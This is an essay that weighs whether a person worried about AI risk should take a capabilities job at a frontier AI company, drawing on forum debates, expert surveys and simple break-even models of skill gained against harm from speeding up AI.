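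One commenter on Rogero's post thought that if the companies had even a 20% chance of aligning a superintelligence, a new employee who raised it to 20.01% would have done something remarkable. Another replied that outside researchers might have an 80% chance if they had enough time, and that the new employee might be shortening that time. On the second commenter's figures, the employee does net harm if she lowers the outsiders' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

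The figure makes sense if either group's success would be enough and the two are independent. Let *a* be the companies' chance and *b* the outsiders'. The chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If she raises *a* by 0.01 points, *P* rises by (1 − *b*) × 0.01, or 0.002 points. If she lowers *b* by *x* points, *P* falls by (1 − *a*)*x*, or 0.8*x*. The two changes cancel when *x* is 0.0025. If the outsiders' chance were also 20%, she could lower it by up to 0.01 points, four times as much, without reducing *P*.

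The first commenter thought the opponent's probabilities were unrealistic. They also complained that Rogero's advice looked like common sense for anyone worried about AI, when it depended on a belief that most such people don't hold, that the companies will fail at alignment where nonprofits could succeed. The formula partly supports this complaint, since most of the disagreement is about *a* and *b*. The formula also assumes that a company would use an outsider's solution. Rogero thought a company's ordinary engineers could apply a good manual written by outsiders, while another commenter thought the company would need its own alignment researchers to do so.

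### For learning first

The older advice was to build skill first. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, set it out in an email that its recipient posted on LessWrong in 2018. Critch gave different advice to career advisers and to people choosing a career. He wanted advisers to stop telling everyone who cares about AI safety to go into AI research so that they would be "around to help make it safe". He feared that people who followed this advice would feel pressure to pretend that their work was relevant to safety, and that companies would fill up with concerned people who reassured everyone without changing anything. He was not worried that they would speed up AI slightly.

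Critch did not want to discourage someone considering capabilities research. He advised her to get into a good graduate school, learn whatever helped her understand safety, and not worry early on about whether she was contributing. He said she should start thinking about the social effects of her research once she could make real advances. One commenter objected that a student who mostly consumes knowledge gets no practice in producing it. The commenter had seen excellent students get lost when they had to find their own problem. Critch had partly allowed for this by saying it was fine for a student to learn by producing research, even if the results were of little value to anyone else.

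Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave more practical advice in *AGI safety career advice* in May 2023. He thought alignment's main shortage was of mentors, so newcomers should first try to find the best mentor they could, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI lab. He recommended looking outside the field because most of the best mentors were not yet working on alignment. But he suggested that anyone starting a PhD choose a supervisor who would be happy to oversee some alignment-relevant work, since a PhD takes years and AGI might come soon. He did not warn that the internships might accelerate AI development.

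Ngo wanted almost everyone to work directly with neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, including people who preferred theory. He thought a junior researcher's ideas were useless until they led to code or a proof, with a partial exception for work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. He thought beginners who could program needed only first-year university mathematics to start. Reproducing published papers would teach them to build algorithms, find errors and interpret results, and they could then try to improve on the papers. Most of this doesn't require a job at a frontier AI company. The internships do, and he and Rogero disagree outright about whether to take them.

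In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala argued that capabilities research itself was good for safety, a claim Critch and Ngo did not make when they recommended learning. Sotala had given up research on AI strategy because its conclusions depended on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew. Sotala reasoned that alignment researchers likewise need capabilities research to show them what they are trying to align. Redwood Research, for example, was then studying safety in language models, which it could not have done before those models existed. Sotala preferred that capabilities research happen early, while it was slow, because delaying it might lead to a sudden burst later that left no time to learn from it.

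A commenter replied that most capabilities work doesn't try to understand how AI works. The commenter compared it to testing a new engine and finding that it runs surprisingly well, which teaches very little compared with opening the engine and filling it with thermometers and pressure gauges. Sotala answered that people need an engine before they can put gauges in it.

Another commenter thought the argument worked only if more capabilities research now would make AGI arrive more gradually. Otherwise, speeding up capabilities would be like having every safety researcher hibernate for some years, losing the work they would have done. A third asked whether safety researchers would prefer a hypothetical ten years before AGI, with only the last two spent on the kind of system that becomes AGI, or six years spent entirely on that kind of system. Sotala's position amounts to choosing the six. One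 commenter already thought the case had been stronger before powerful language models existed, and researchers now have far more capable models to study than they had in 2022.

### Learning and advancing the state of the art

In a LessWrong comment on Bensinger's post, 307th worried that the people most likely to follow its advice were those who would benefit from working on capabilities for a while. 307th accepted that some people at the cutting edge, such as OpenAI's researchers, should turn to alignment, but thought that newcomers who did the same would be trying to control systems they barely understood.

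Another commenter replied that the post had not told newcomers to stay away. The commenter understood capabilities work to mean advancing the state of the art, and said that studying and most machine learning work don't do that. The commenter had spent six months learning about reinforcement learning and transformers, the design behind most language models, without advancing the state of the art. They also predicted that more than half of alignment researchers would not count a start-up that sells applications of existing models as capabilities work in the post's sense.

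This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between the two camps. Soares wanted researchers to run experiments on existing models, and Mowshowitz wanted people to gain experience away from the frontier. Neither objects to an engineer reproducing papers at home, as Ngo advised. The distinction doesn't help her with the job she has been offered, because that job is to advance the state of the art by making the next frontier model faster to train.

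307th didn't think the line could be drawn there. People learn research by having new ideas and trying them out, and 307th had learned a lot from ideas that turned out to be wrong or that someone else had already had. So 307th recommended trying to beat the best result so far on a set of Atari video games, a common test for learning programs. A student who avoided trying each promising idea for fear of speeding up AGI would understand AI less well. She would also fear AGI more, because she would never find out that most of her ideas didn't work.

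Another commenter agreed that people should try out their ideas, but thought 307th was wrong to suggest that reading was the only alternative. The commenter said a student could also rebuild known systems and test where they break. If she did make a real advance, she could put it in her "filing cabinet and walk away". On the EA Forum copy of Bensinger's post, someone saw no fundamental difference between learning the basics and doing new research, since both increase a person's understanding. This commenter therefore defended some private capabilities research, but thought publishing it would usually be very silly.

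Keeping results in a filing cabinet is a reasonable answer for a student or an independent researcher, who can decide what to do with her results. An employee can't do this, because the company owns what she discovers and has hired her to put it into the next model. Bensinger's post also warned that private results leak over time, and that just hearing something is possible can help competitors. Whether a researcher can learn without advancing the state of the art therefore depends heavily on where she works. A doctoral student may have trouble too, since she has to publish to advance her career. The commenter who suggested the filing cabinet advised such students not to seek out research on whatever most directly limits progress, but thought that most machine learning PhDs contribute little to it anyway.

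### How readers took the advice

Some readers took the advice more broadly than its defenders said they should. 307th described a discussion elsewhere in which someone was considering a machine learning PhD but worried that it would require capabilities research. The reply was that they should make sure any such research was unimportant. 307th thought this was terrible advice for someone at the stage when they have the most to learn and are least likely to bring AGI closer.

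In May 2023 a job-hunter asked in a comment on Soares's *Request* which jobs it covered. The job-hunter wanted to work in safety, was struggling to enter the field from outside the US, and was thinking of joining an AI company to learn. The job-hunter considered work on OpenAI's next model clearly out, but asked about building OpenAI's web pages, working on infrastructure at a smaller company such as Cohere, working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or taking a job at Google unrelated to AI. A commenter answered that the dangerous part was advancing the frontier, and that the job-hunter should work on applications of existing AI. The same commenter ruled out even web and infrastructure work for any company that was advancing capabilities.

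Mowshowitz had been less permissive about applications in his written advice that year. He thought that working on the core capabilities of language models was worse, but that successful applications bring in money for more capabilities work, so the more promising an application was, the more he would worry about it. Following both answers would have meant finding an application that was useful enough to learn from but unlikely to attract investors.

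In October 2023, 307th returned to the subject with *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, which argued that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing people who worked on alignment. The post described young people who gave up on AI PhDs, researchers who kept their results to themselves and programmers who dropped ideas for apps. 307th expected this to make alignment research worse, because researchers would have less computing power, less contact with the newest systems and less of the know-how that comes from building them. 307th also expected the companies to build AGI anyway, with fewer staff who worried about it.

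Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the post overgeneralised. He agreed that the drawbacks were real, but doubted that alignment research depended much on the newest models and know-how. He wanted people to weigh each case separately and keep reassessing it. For example, he thought someone who had joined OpenAI to argue for safety should ask after a while what they were really working on and whether they were still arguing for safety. 307th thought that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about acceleration. Byrnes called that a really bad plan, because some actions speed up AI a great deal for very little benefit to safety. Another commenter suggested that people worry less about acceleration early in their careers and more as they become able to cause it.

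307th did not count the people who had stayed away, and described young people in general terms rather than naming cases. The job-hunter and the prospective PhD student are better evidence. They show that the warnings made some newcomers hesitate over jobs and degrees that many of the people giving the warnings would have considered acceptable. But both were still asking what to do, and neither exchange records what they did next.

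It is also unclear how long newcomers had been hearing such warnings. In the discussion of Sotala's post in June 2022, one commenter remembered LessWrong as mostly neutral about capabilities research until that spring, when they had written a post asking why people there weren't more hostile to it. Another remembered hostility from much earlier and gave examples. The first replied that those examples criticised OpenAI's original plan to give AI to everyone, not machine learning researchers in general. If the first commenter is right, the forums are unlikely to have put many people off machine learning before 2022.

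## When do the skills gained outweigh the harm of speeding up AI?

People who know the field well are as divided on this as the forum writers. For its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours ran an anonymous survey of the 22 people it thought best informed, including people it knew to disagree. Eleven answered. Five thought it was acceptable for at least some people to take a capabilities job, usually under conditions. Four opposed such jobs or were sceptical of them by default. One accepted some kinds of capabilities work but not the kind in our engineer's offer, and one wrote only about safety research that overlaps with capabilities work.

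80,000 Hours thinks the replies probably represent the range of views among the people it approached, but the replies can't show how common each view is. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, half didn't answer, and readers can't tell which of the eleven worked for a frontier AI company. The replies are also old, and at least one expert seems to have written before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

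The experts in favour mostly argued that a junior employee learns a lot while having little effect on AI progress. One thought this held even for people who consider capabilities work fairly harmful, but would reconsider if a month's progress in capabilities did much more harm than a month's progress in alignment did good. Another would support taking a job for the skills only if the person kept in touch with people who worry about AI risk, and joining a company to lobby it on safety only if the job was very senior.

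Some of the benefits the experts listed had nothing to do with skill. One expert thought that safety researchers did much of their good by influencing the norms of their companies and of machine learning, and so wanted concerned people in many different teams. Another cared most about trust among the leading companies, because they need it to agree on rules that would stop more reckless companies from forming. In this expert's view, an employee who honestly lowers by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it has done enough good to justify working on capabilities, while 0.1% may be too little. The expert thought that people who can't tell whether they are having this effect should stay out of capabilities research, which would exclude most people two years out of university.

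The opponents thought that the harm of acceleration outweighed all of this. One added that conscientious people send a collective signal by refusing capabilities work, and that each person who accepts such work weakens the signal. Another objected most to publishing. This expert argued that someone who releases a new method or excites investors speeds up every competitor, so a concerned engineer should look for a company that keeps its research private and doesn't push the frontier.

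### One person among thousands

One of the experts in favour estimated how little a single person speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, an average person who joins for a year brings advanced AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half.

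Everyone who works on safety loses the same hour and a half, so if there are 1,000 of them, together they lose two months of one person's work. More generally, with *S* safety workers and *C* capabilities workers, the safety field loses *S*/*C* years of work for each year of average capabilities work. The harm therefore depends on the size of the AI industry relative to the safety field.

One forum commenter estimated that a year of alignment work does ten times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm, so a person who did a year of each would lose only 10% of their impact. This leaves out any good they could have done in the year they spent on capabilities. But the commenter thought that most newcomers couldn't get a safety job, a mentor or a grant, and so wouldn't have done useful safety work that year anyway. Our engineer, whom the safety team turned down, may be one of them.

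The expert who gave the NeurIPS figure also explicitly assumed that faster AI progress today does fairly little harm to safety. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the 1/6,000 figure and still think the job does too much harm.

Another expert in the survey objected to using averages, because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress in AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) gave a figure that supports this, writing that only a few thousand technical experts have the know-how to pursue superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He mentioned the figure in passing, to argue that the US government could stop a race towards such systems if it wanted to, and did not explain how he arrived at it. It matches Mowshowitz's 2024 estimate of how many people were advancing the frontier in dangerous ways. If 3,000 people advance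 the frontier rather than 10,000, each year that one of them works takes a combined third of a year from 1,000 safety workers, instead of a tenth.

A new hire is not yet one of those few thousand, so the figure probably overstates the harm she does in her first year. It also suggests that the skills she would learn are scarce, which makes her more useful to a safety team later.

The concentration of talent in a few people changes her decision only if she is much better at one kind of work than the other. If she is five times as productive as the average engineer, her year at the company does five times the harm, but each later year of safety work probably does about five times the good. The expert who stressed concentration concluded that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, by slowing one field and speeding up the other. The impact is exactly double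 only if the two effects are the same size.

### A worked example

A small model clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and that six years remain in which human safety work can still make a difference. If our engineer could go straight into safety, she would do one unit of good a year, or six in total. If she spends the first year on capabilities, she has five years left for safety and does *m* units of good in each.

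Let *k* be the harm that all capabilities workers do in a year, divided by the good that all safety workers do in a year. The safety workers do 1,000 units of good, so the capabilities workers do 1,000*k* units of harm. Her share is one ten-thousandth of that, or 0.1*k*. The detour breaks even when

5*m* − 0.1*k* = 6, which means *m* = (6 + 0.1*k*) / 5.

With only two years left, she has one year of safety work after the detour, and the condition becomes *m* = 2 + 0.1*k*.

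| Years left | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1.22 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Two | 2.1 | 3 | 12 |

If six years remain and *k* is 1, her year at the company has to make her 22% more productive at safety research. She would need 20% even if the job did no harm, because she gives up a year of safety work to take it. The harm is as large as the loss of that year only when *k* reaches 10, which is also the value at which a talented person who picks safety over capabilities really does have double the impact. At *k* = 100 she would have to become more than three times as productive, almost entirely to make up for the harm.

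A sensible value for *k* is about 1 if a year of capabilities work brings advanced AI one year closer and the only harm is the loss of one year of safety research at today's pace. It could be higher because the lost year is the one just before advanced AI arrives, when the safety field may be larger and its researchers may have better models to study. Governments and people working their way into positions of influence also lose a year. But *k* could also be lower, because growth in computing power drives progress too, so a year without any capabilities researchers might delay advanced AI by much less than a year. One expert in the survey also thought that faster progress would leave fewer competitors in the race when it matters most. For someone who thinks that faster progress now makes AI safer overall, *k* would be negative, and speeding up AI would count in the job's favour.

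The experts rarely gave numbers, but much of their disagreement is about *k*, the harm done by a month of capabilities progress relative to the good done by a month of alignment progress. One expert would reconsider if *k* were high. Estimates of how much a job teaches can't determine *k*.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that she moves to safety research after a year. She might stay in capabilities because she enjoys the work, depends on the salary or has come to share her colleagues' views. If there is an even chance that she stays for all six years, she has to be 2.54 times as productive in the case where she leaves, 3.8 times if *k* is 10, and 16.4 times if *k* is 100. Her chance of leaving can therefore matter more than the skills she gains.

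The model also counts every year of safety work equally. If the last three of the six years count double, for instance because researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones, the figure for *k* = 1 falls from 1.22 to about 1.14. But losing a year at the end then matters more too, so *k* should rise, and the two changes partly cancel. The model also uses the average researcher's effect instead of the effect of adding one more. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, an extra person adds only half as much as the average one. This reduces the harm she does by speeding up AI, though it may also reduce the value of her safety work.

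### How much time is left

Moving from six years to two changes the results in the table as much as a large change in *k* does, and recent forecasts vary by much more than four years. Patel (2026) is a podcast host who often interviews AI researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

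The evaluation organisation METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its heavy use of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel also argues that AI research suits current models, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works and can find out by testing it.

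Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil disagrees with faster forecasts mainly about whether AI systems can keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of computer chips, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

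If human safety work stops mattering when AI can do the research, our engineer is in the two-year row or lower under Patel's forecast. If it matters until 2030, she has about three years and must become 1.55 times as productive at *k* = 1, twice as productive at *k* = 10 and 6.5 times as productive at *k* = 100. With Erdil's median, she has about thirteen years, and the figures fall to 1.09, 1.17 and 1.92. Someone who expects AI to arrive that late can justify the detour with a modest gain in skill, even at a fairly high *k*. These dates are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, though, and people may still have useful work afterwards, such as checking what automated safety researchers produce.

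Most people aren't sure which forecast to believe. Suppose she thinks two years and thirteen years are equally likely, and that *k* is 10. The break-even figure is 3 for two years and 1.17 for thirteen. The combined figure is 1.31, close to the slow scenario's, because that scenario contains nearly all of her working years. This supports Todd's advice that younger people should plan for somewhat slower scenarios. But a year of safety work may be worth more in the fast scenario, where fewer people have time to do any. If it is worth five times as much there, and the harm grows in the same proportion, the combined figure rises to about 1.7.

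Automation makes the harm of speeding up AI harder to estimate. Anthropic's agents already work several times as many interactive hours as its employees. The forecasts don't show whether one more engineer would matter less in a company where AI does most of the work, or more because she directs dozens of agents.

### Work that sets the pace

The model gives every capabilities worker an equal share of the harm, which is wrong. One expert in an 80,000 Hours survey singled out *AGI-bottleneck work*, meaning capabilities work on whatever most limits progress towards general AI. The main example was making large models cheaper to train.

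Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 capabilities workers do this kind of work and cause all the harm. Each of them is then responsible for *k* units a year rather than 0.1*k*, and the other 9,000 for none. For someone in a bottleneck job with six years left, the break-even figures become 1.4, 3.2 and 21.2, so she reads the table one column further right. For everyone else the figure is 1.2 whatever *k* is, because they lose only the year.

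Our engineer has been offered a bottleneck job, speeding up the software that trains the next model. One expert advised avoiding such work unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or the person took careful steps to limit the harm, and said that learning or career benefits were not enough. The expert who thought junior employees should usually take the job made no such exception for technical roles. These two would probably give her opposite answers, although both thought the question was hard.

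The expert was much less concerned about other work. They didn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work, thought applications should be judged mainly by their effect on the problem they address, and told students not to worry. Even bottleneck work may make little difference if it only suits today's hardware or if several other groups are doing nearly the same thing. Work that removes no bottleneck can still speed up AI by persuading others to spend more on large models. The expert thought published bottleneck work was probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so".

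People also disagree about where the bottleneck in AI progress lies. A LessWrong commenter thought that almost nothing brought AGI closer except scaling (training ever larger models), then added work on making AI systems pursue goals as a second exception. 80,000 Hours also thinks scaling contributes most. If AI systems take over research, the bottleneck may move again, and a job that looks harmless when a researcher accepts it could be at the bottleneck within a year.

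Secrecy limits the harm less than some of the experts hoped. A frontier AI company may keep our engineer's training software to itself, so competitors can't copy it, but the company is among those advancing AI fastest. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one company can also speed up others, through leaks or by making them race. It adds that companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so slower progress at other companies may partly offset one company's gain.

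### Work that can't be hurried

In the model, a year of safety work counts the same whoever does it and whenever they do it. Soares argues against this, because some research has to be done serially. In *a note about differential technological development*, he supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces, but if capabilities researchers bring it forward by two years, nobody can finish them, even if those same researchers also complete all 900 years of the other work.

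An expert in the survey made a similar argument with different numbers. Suppose humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone causes a catastrophe, and one alignment problem takes twenty years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. At a steady rate, researchers can solve half of the problem in the five years after AGI, so they need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If AGI arrives after nine years, they will have solved only 95% of the problem when the catastrophe happens.

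An engineer who shortens the wait by an hour and a half is very unlikely to affect whether the safety work is finished in time. But one more person doing parallel safety work is also unlikely to affect this, and in Soares's view makes no difference at all if the serial work is what runs late. In the model, Soares's view means that *k* is extremely high for anyone whose skills suit parallel research. A job in training infrastructure mainly teaches such skills, so the engineer would be giving up scarce time for serial work to gain skills that are not scarce.

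One reader of the post asked Soares to estimate how bad acceleration is, and suspected that its effect on when AGI arrives often mattered less than other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build it. The reader cared more about the length of the period between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it was worth 0.5 to 1% of the future's value. Another reader replied that this length would probably be negative, because people would build a superintelligence before they understood it.

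Another commenter pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineers have often worked much faster in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. A third commenter suggested that researchers may not need a complete theory, because they could use the AI systems they already know how to align to help align slightly stronger ones, as long as this work stayed ahead of capabilities.

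AI's recent results in mathematics weaken Soares's argument but don't refute it. Patel reports that an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Theoretical work that used to take decades may therefore not always take that long. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Soares was mainly worried about that kind of work, because he thought alignment needed new concepts more than proofs.

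### The overhang argument

Some people think that speeding up AI now could leave more time later. One argument concerns the hardware overhang, in which chips pile up while research is slow and progress then comes in a rush. The expert who described AGI-bottleneck work gave another, based on a *spending overhang*. If companies already spend heavily on training large models, they have less room to increase their spending suddenly when AGI is close. Researchers would then have longer to study models that are nearly AGI, and institutions would have longer to adapt.

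Extra time with nearly-AGI models can outweigh the loss of total time, but only if those late years are much more useful than the early ones. Suppose slow progress gives the world five ordinary years and one year with nearly-AGI models, while faster progress gives it three ordinary years and two with such models. The faster path is a year shorter overall, and it is better only if a year with nearly-AGI models is worth more than two ordinary years. The expert noted that the benefit is limited because much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and because the alignment field keeps growing whether or not capabilities advance.

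OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend building and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of computing power, which would make an overhang worse. It thinks this casts doubt on his sincerity but doesn't refute the argument.

The overhang argument gives the engineer fairly weak support. Her software would help the company use its chips better now, leaving a smaller jump in capabilities for later. But it could also shorten the last stage of AI development if AI systems can speed up their own development on a fixed stock of chips, which Kokotajlo thinks is more likely than not. To rely on the argument, she would have to believe that her work smooths progress more than it shortens that last stage, which the argument doesn't show.

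### Would someone else do it anyway?

The harm term in the model shrinks if someone else would otherwise have taken the job. If that person would have done 90% as much to speed up AI, the engineer adds only a tenth of the harm, or 0.01*k* instead of 0.1*k*. But if AI companies are short of people, as 80,000 Hours argues, that person may well take another job at the same company or a competitor, and the industry still gains an engineer.

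80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is "too hard to model" in most cases for it to be an important factor. It adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do work they believe is harmful, even if it would happen anyway.

The replaceability argument also applies to the safety job she wants later. If someone else would do 90% of her work there too, the good she does shrinks by the same factor as the harm, and *m* has to be as high as before. Replaceability helps her case only if she is easier to replace at the company than in safety research. That may be true. 80,000 Hours says that jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk can be very hard to fill, because they need a lot of skill and a thorough understanding of the risks. An engineer who has just learned those skills could then be harder to replace in safety than she was in capabilities.

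The next candidate would also learn from the job. But if our engineer would take that knowledge to a safety team and the next candidate wouldn't, that is a better reason for her to accept than the claim that her harm doesn't count.

### Harm now for more good later

The arithmetic so far gives equal weight to a unit of harm and a unit of good. Many people think this is wrong when the person weighing them would also cause the harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* compares taking a harmful job in order to do good to killing one person and using their organs to save five, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. Its default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good.

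Some of the article's reasons would persuade someone who cares only about consequences. A harmful job can damage a person's reputation and that of any movement she belongs to, and can make it more acceptable for people without her good intentions to take similar jobs. She has also probably overestimated the benefits, because anyone who picks the best-looking of several plans tends to pick one she is too optimistic about. The article tells people to be especially careful when they would gain money or status from the harm, as our engineer would.

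The other reasons are about rights and moral uncertainty. The article cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. 80,000 Hours concludes that even a convinced consequentialist should give the other views some weight.

It doesn't rule out harm altogether. Its rough impression of the literature is that many people accept serious harm when the benefits are about 100 times larger. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and people who put more weight on moral rules might want over 1,000. In the model, the benefit of the detour is 5*m* − 6 and the harm is 0.1*k*. If she requires the benefit to be *R* times the harm, she breaks even when

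*m* = (6 + 0.1*kR*) / 5.

So a stricter moral standard has the same effect as a higher *k*. At *k* = 1, a person who requires benefits 10 times the harm needs *m* = 1.4, one who requires 100 times needs 3.2, and one who requires 1,000 times needs 21.2. An engineer who doubts that AI is very dangerous but takes a strict view of doing harm may reach the same decision as one who is far more worried but only weighs the benefits against the harm.

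80,000 Hours would accept a much lower ratio, perhaps between two and five, if the harm is a side effect and not the means to the good. At *k* = 1, that requires an *m* of only 1.24 to 1.3. Whether the harm is a side effect in her case is debatable. She would be paid to make training faster, so the acceleration would not be an accident. But her plan doesn't depend on it. She would learn just as much if the company never used her software, which suggests that the harm is a side effect.

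Another question in the article is whether the people who are worse off have consented, and her case is weaker here. If the job makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, it does so for everyone alive, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Drivers also impose small risks on strangers, but society regulates driving and has mostly accepted the risk. 80,000 Hours says it's probably best not to take a job whose benefits are between 1 and 100 times its harms if the people affected haven't consented, though this depends on the situation. It didn't put AI jobs on its list of jobs that the harm might rule out, and it cites its analysis of work at leading AI labs as an example of how hard such judgments are.

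Its last reason is that there is often a similar job that does less harm. This matters a great deal to our engineer, because the model compared the detour with going straight into safety, and the safety team has already turned her down. A fairer comparison may be with a year at a company that builds products on existing models without pushing the frontier. Suppose that after such a year she would do *m*′ units of good a year in safety. If six years remain and the other job does no harm, the frontier job is better when

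5*m* − 0.1*k* > 5*m*′, which means *m* − *m*′ > 0.02*k*.

At *k* = 1, the frontier job has to add only 0.02 units a year more than the other job, which is 2% of what she would have done by going straight into safety. The required margin rises to 0.2 at *k* = 10 and 2 at *k* = 100. If she also wants the extra benefit to be 100 times the harm, she needs a margin of 2 even at *k* = 1.

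## How does working at an AI company change people who care about safety?

Most of the break-even figures so far assume that our engineer leaves for safety research after her year at the company. Let *p* be the chance that she does, and suppose that otherwise she stays in capabilities work for all six years. The detour then breaks even when

*m* = (6 + 0.1*kp* + 0.6*k*(1 − *p*)) / 5*p*.

At *k* = 1, she needs 1.22 if she is certain to leave, 1.37 if the chance is 90%, 1.66 at 75% and 5.18 at 25%. When she accepts the offer, she probably feels certain she will leave, but many things could keep her there. Even if she does leave, restrictions on what she can say may make her less useful to safety.

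### Colleagues and beliefs

*Value drift* is a change in someone's beliefs or aims that comes from their surroundings rather than from reasons they would endorse. Every day, an engineer at a frontier AI company would hear the case for building powerful models from people she likes. She would hear the case against it mostly from strangers, and she would also have a motive to believe that her own work does no harm.

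A company's outlook can change even if nobody in it changes their mind. If the most worried employees leave first and the new ones are less worried, those who stay will find their views have become unusual. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 staff. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people can't show how far the culture has changed, but growth on that scale would make some change likely.

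The best-known recent move from AI risk circles into capabilities work started outside the frontier AI companies. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Epoch's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and some effective altruists criticised the move.

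The founders' aims may not have drifted. At least one of them, Barnett, had argued on the EA Forum in 2023 against an indefinite pause, well before the company existed. If their aims did drift, they did so while the three worked at an organisation funded by people worried about AI. Staying away from frontier AI companies doesn't guarantee that someone's aims will stay the same.

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI remain worried about safety, which suggests that working there doesn't simply wear down people's concern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and several said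 executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

"Many" could mean a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The account is still hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone inside adopts the company's view. But our engineer could keep all her beliefs and still never leave, and an employee who thinks the models are too dangerous but keeps training them speeds up AI as much as a colleague who isn't worried.

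Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, disputed the common account that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel wrote, as a criticism, that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of people worried about AI before he took either job. If this is true, Coxon's case closely resembles our engineer's, since he took capabilities jobs while worried about AI and stayed worried. He did not go straight into safety research after resigning, and in November he was speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

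Earlier departures also show that concern about safety can survive years inside a company. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, although some said that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, left in May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

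Leike and Kokotajlo had been hired to work on safety or governance, so they could compare what the company did with what it had promised them. An engineer who makes training faster has no such promise to judge the company by.

A rate can't be estimated from these cases, because a resignation over safety makes the news, while an engineer who planned to stay for one year and stays for six has no reason to announce it. To estimate *p*, a researcher would need to know how many people joined planning to leave for safety work and what each of them did.

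The usual precaution against absorbing a company's views is to write down one's own before joining and keep talking to people outside. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they easily absorb the beliefs around them. He had already published his main views on AI and planned to stay in contact with people who held a variety of others, but he did not rule out learning things that would move him closer to his colleagues' views.

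That seems right, because some of what employees learn is true. A written record can show our engineer that her views have changed, but not whether they changed for good reasons. To judge that, she could ask whether the new reasons would have persuaded her before she joined, and try them on someone who doesn't work there. Fear of OpenAI and of China is worth testing this way, since Coxon said it sometimes seemed excessive at Anthropic and could help people justify pushing ahead.

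### Pay and equity

Leaving is harder for a person whose mortgage depends on her high salary. Equity, a share in the ownership of the company, gives her a reason to want the company to succeed. It also gives her a reason to stay, because the shares become hers only when they *vest* after a set period.

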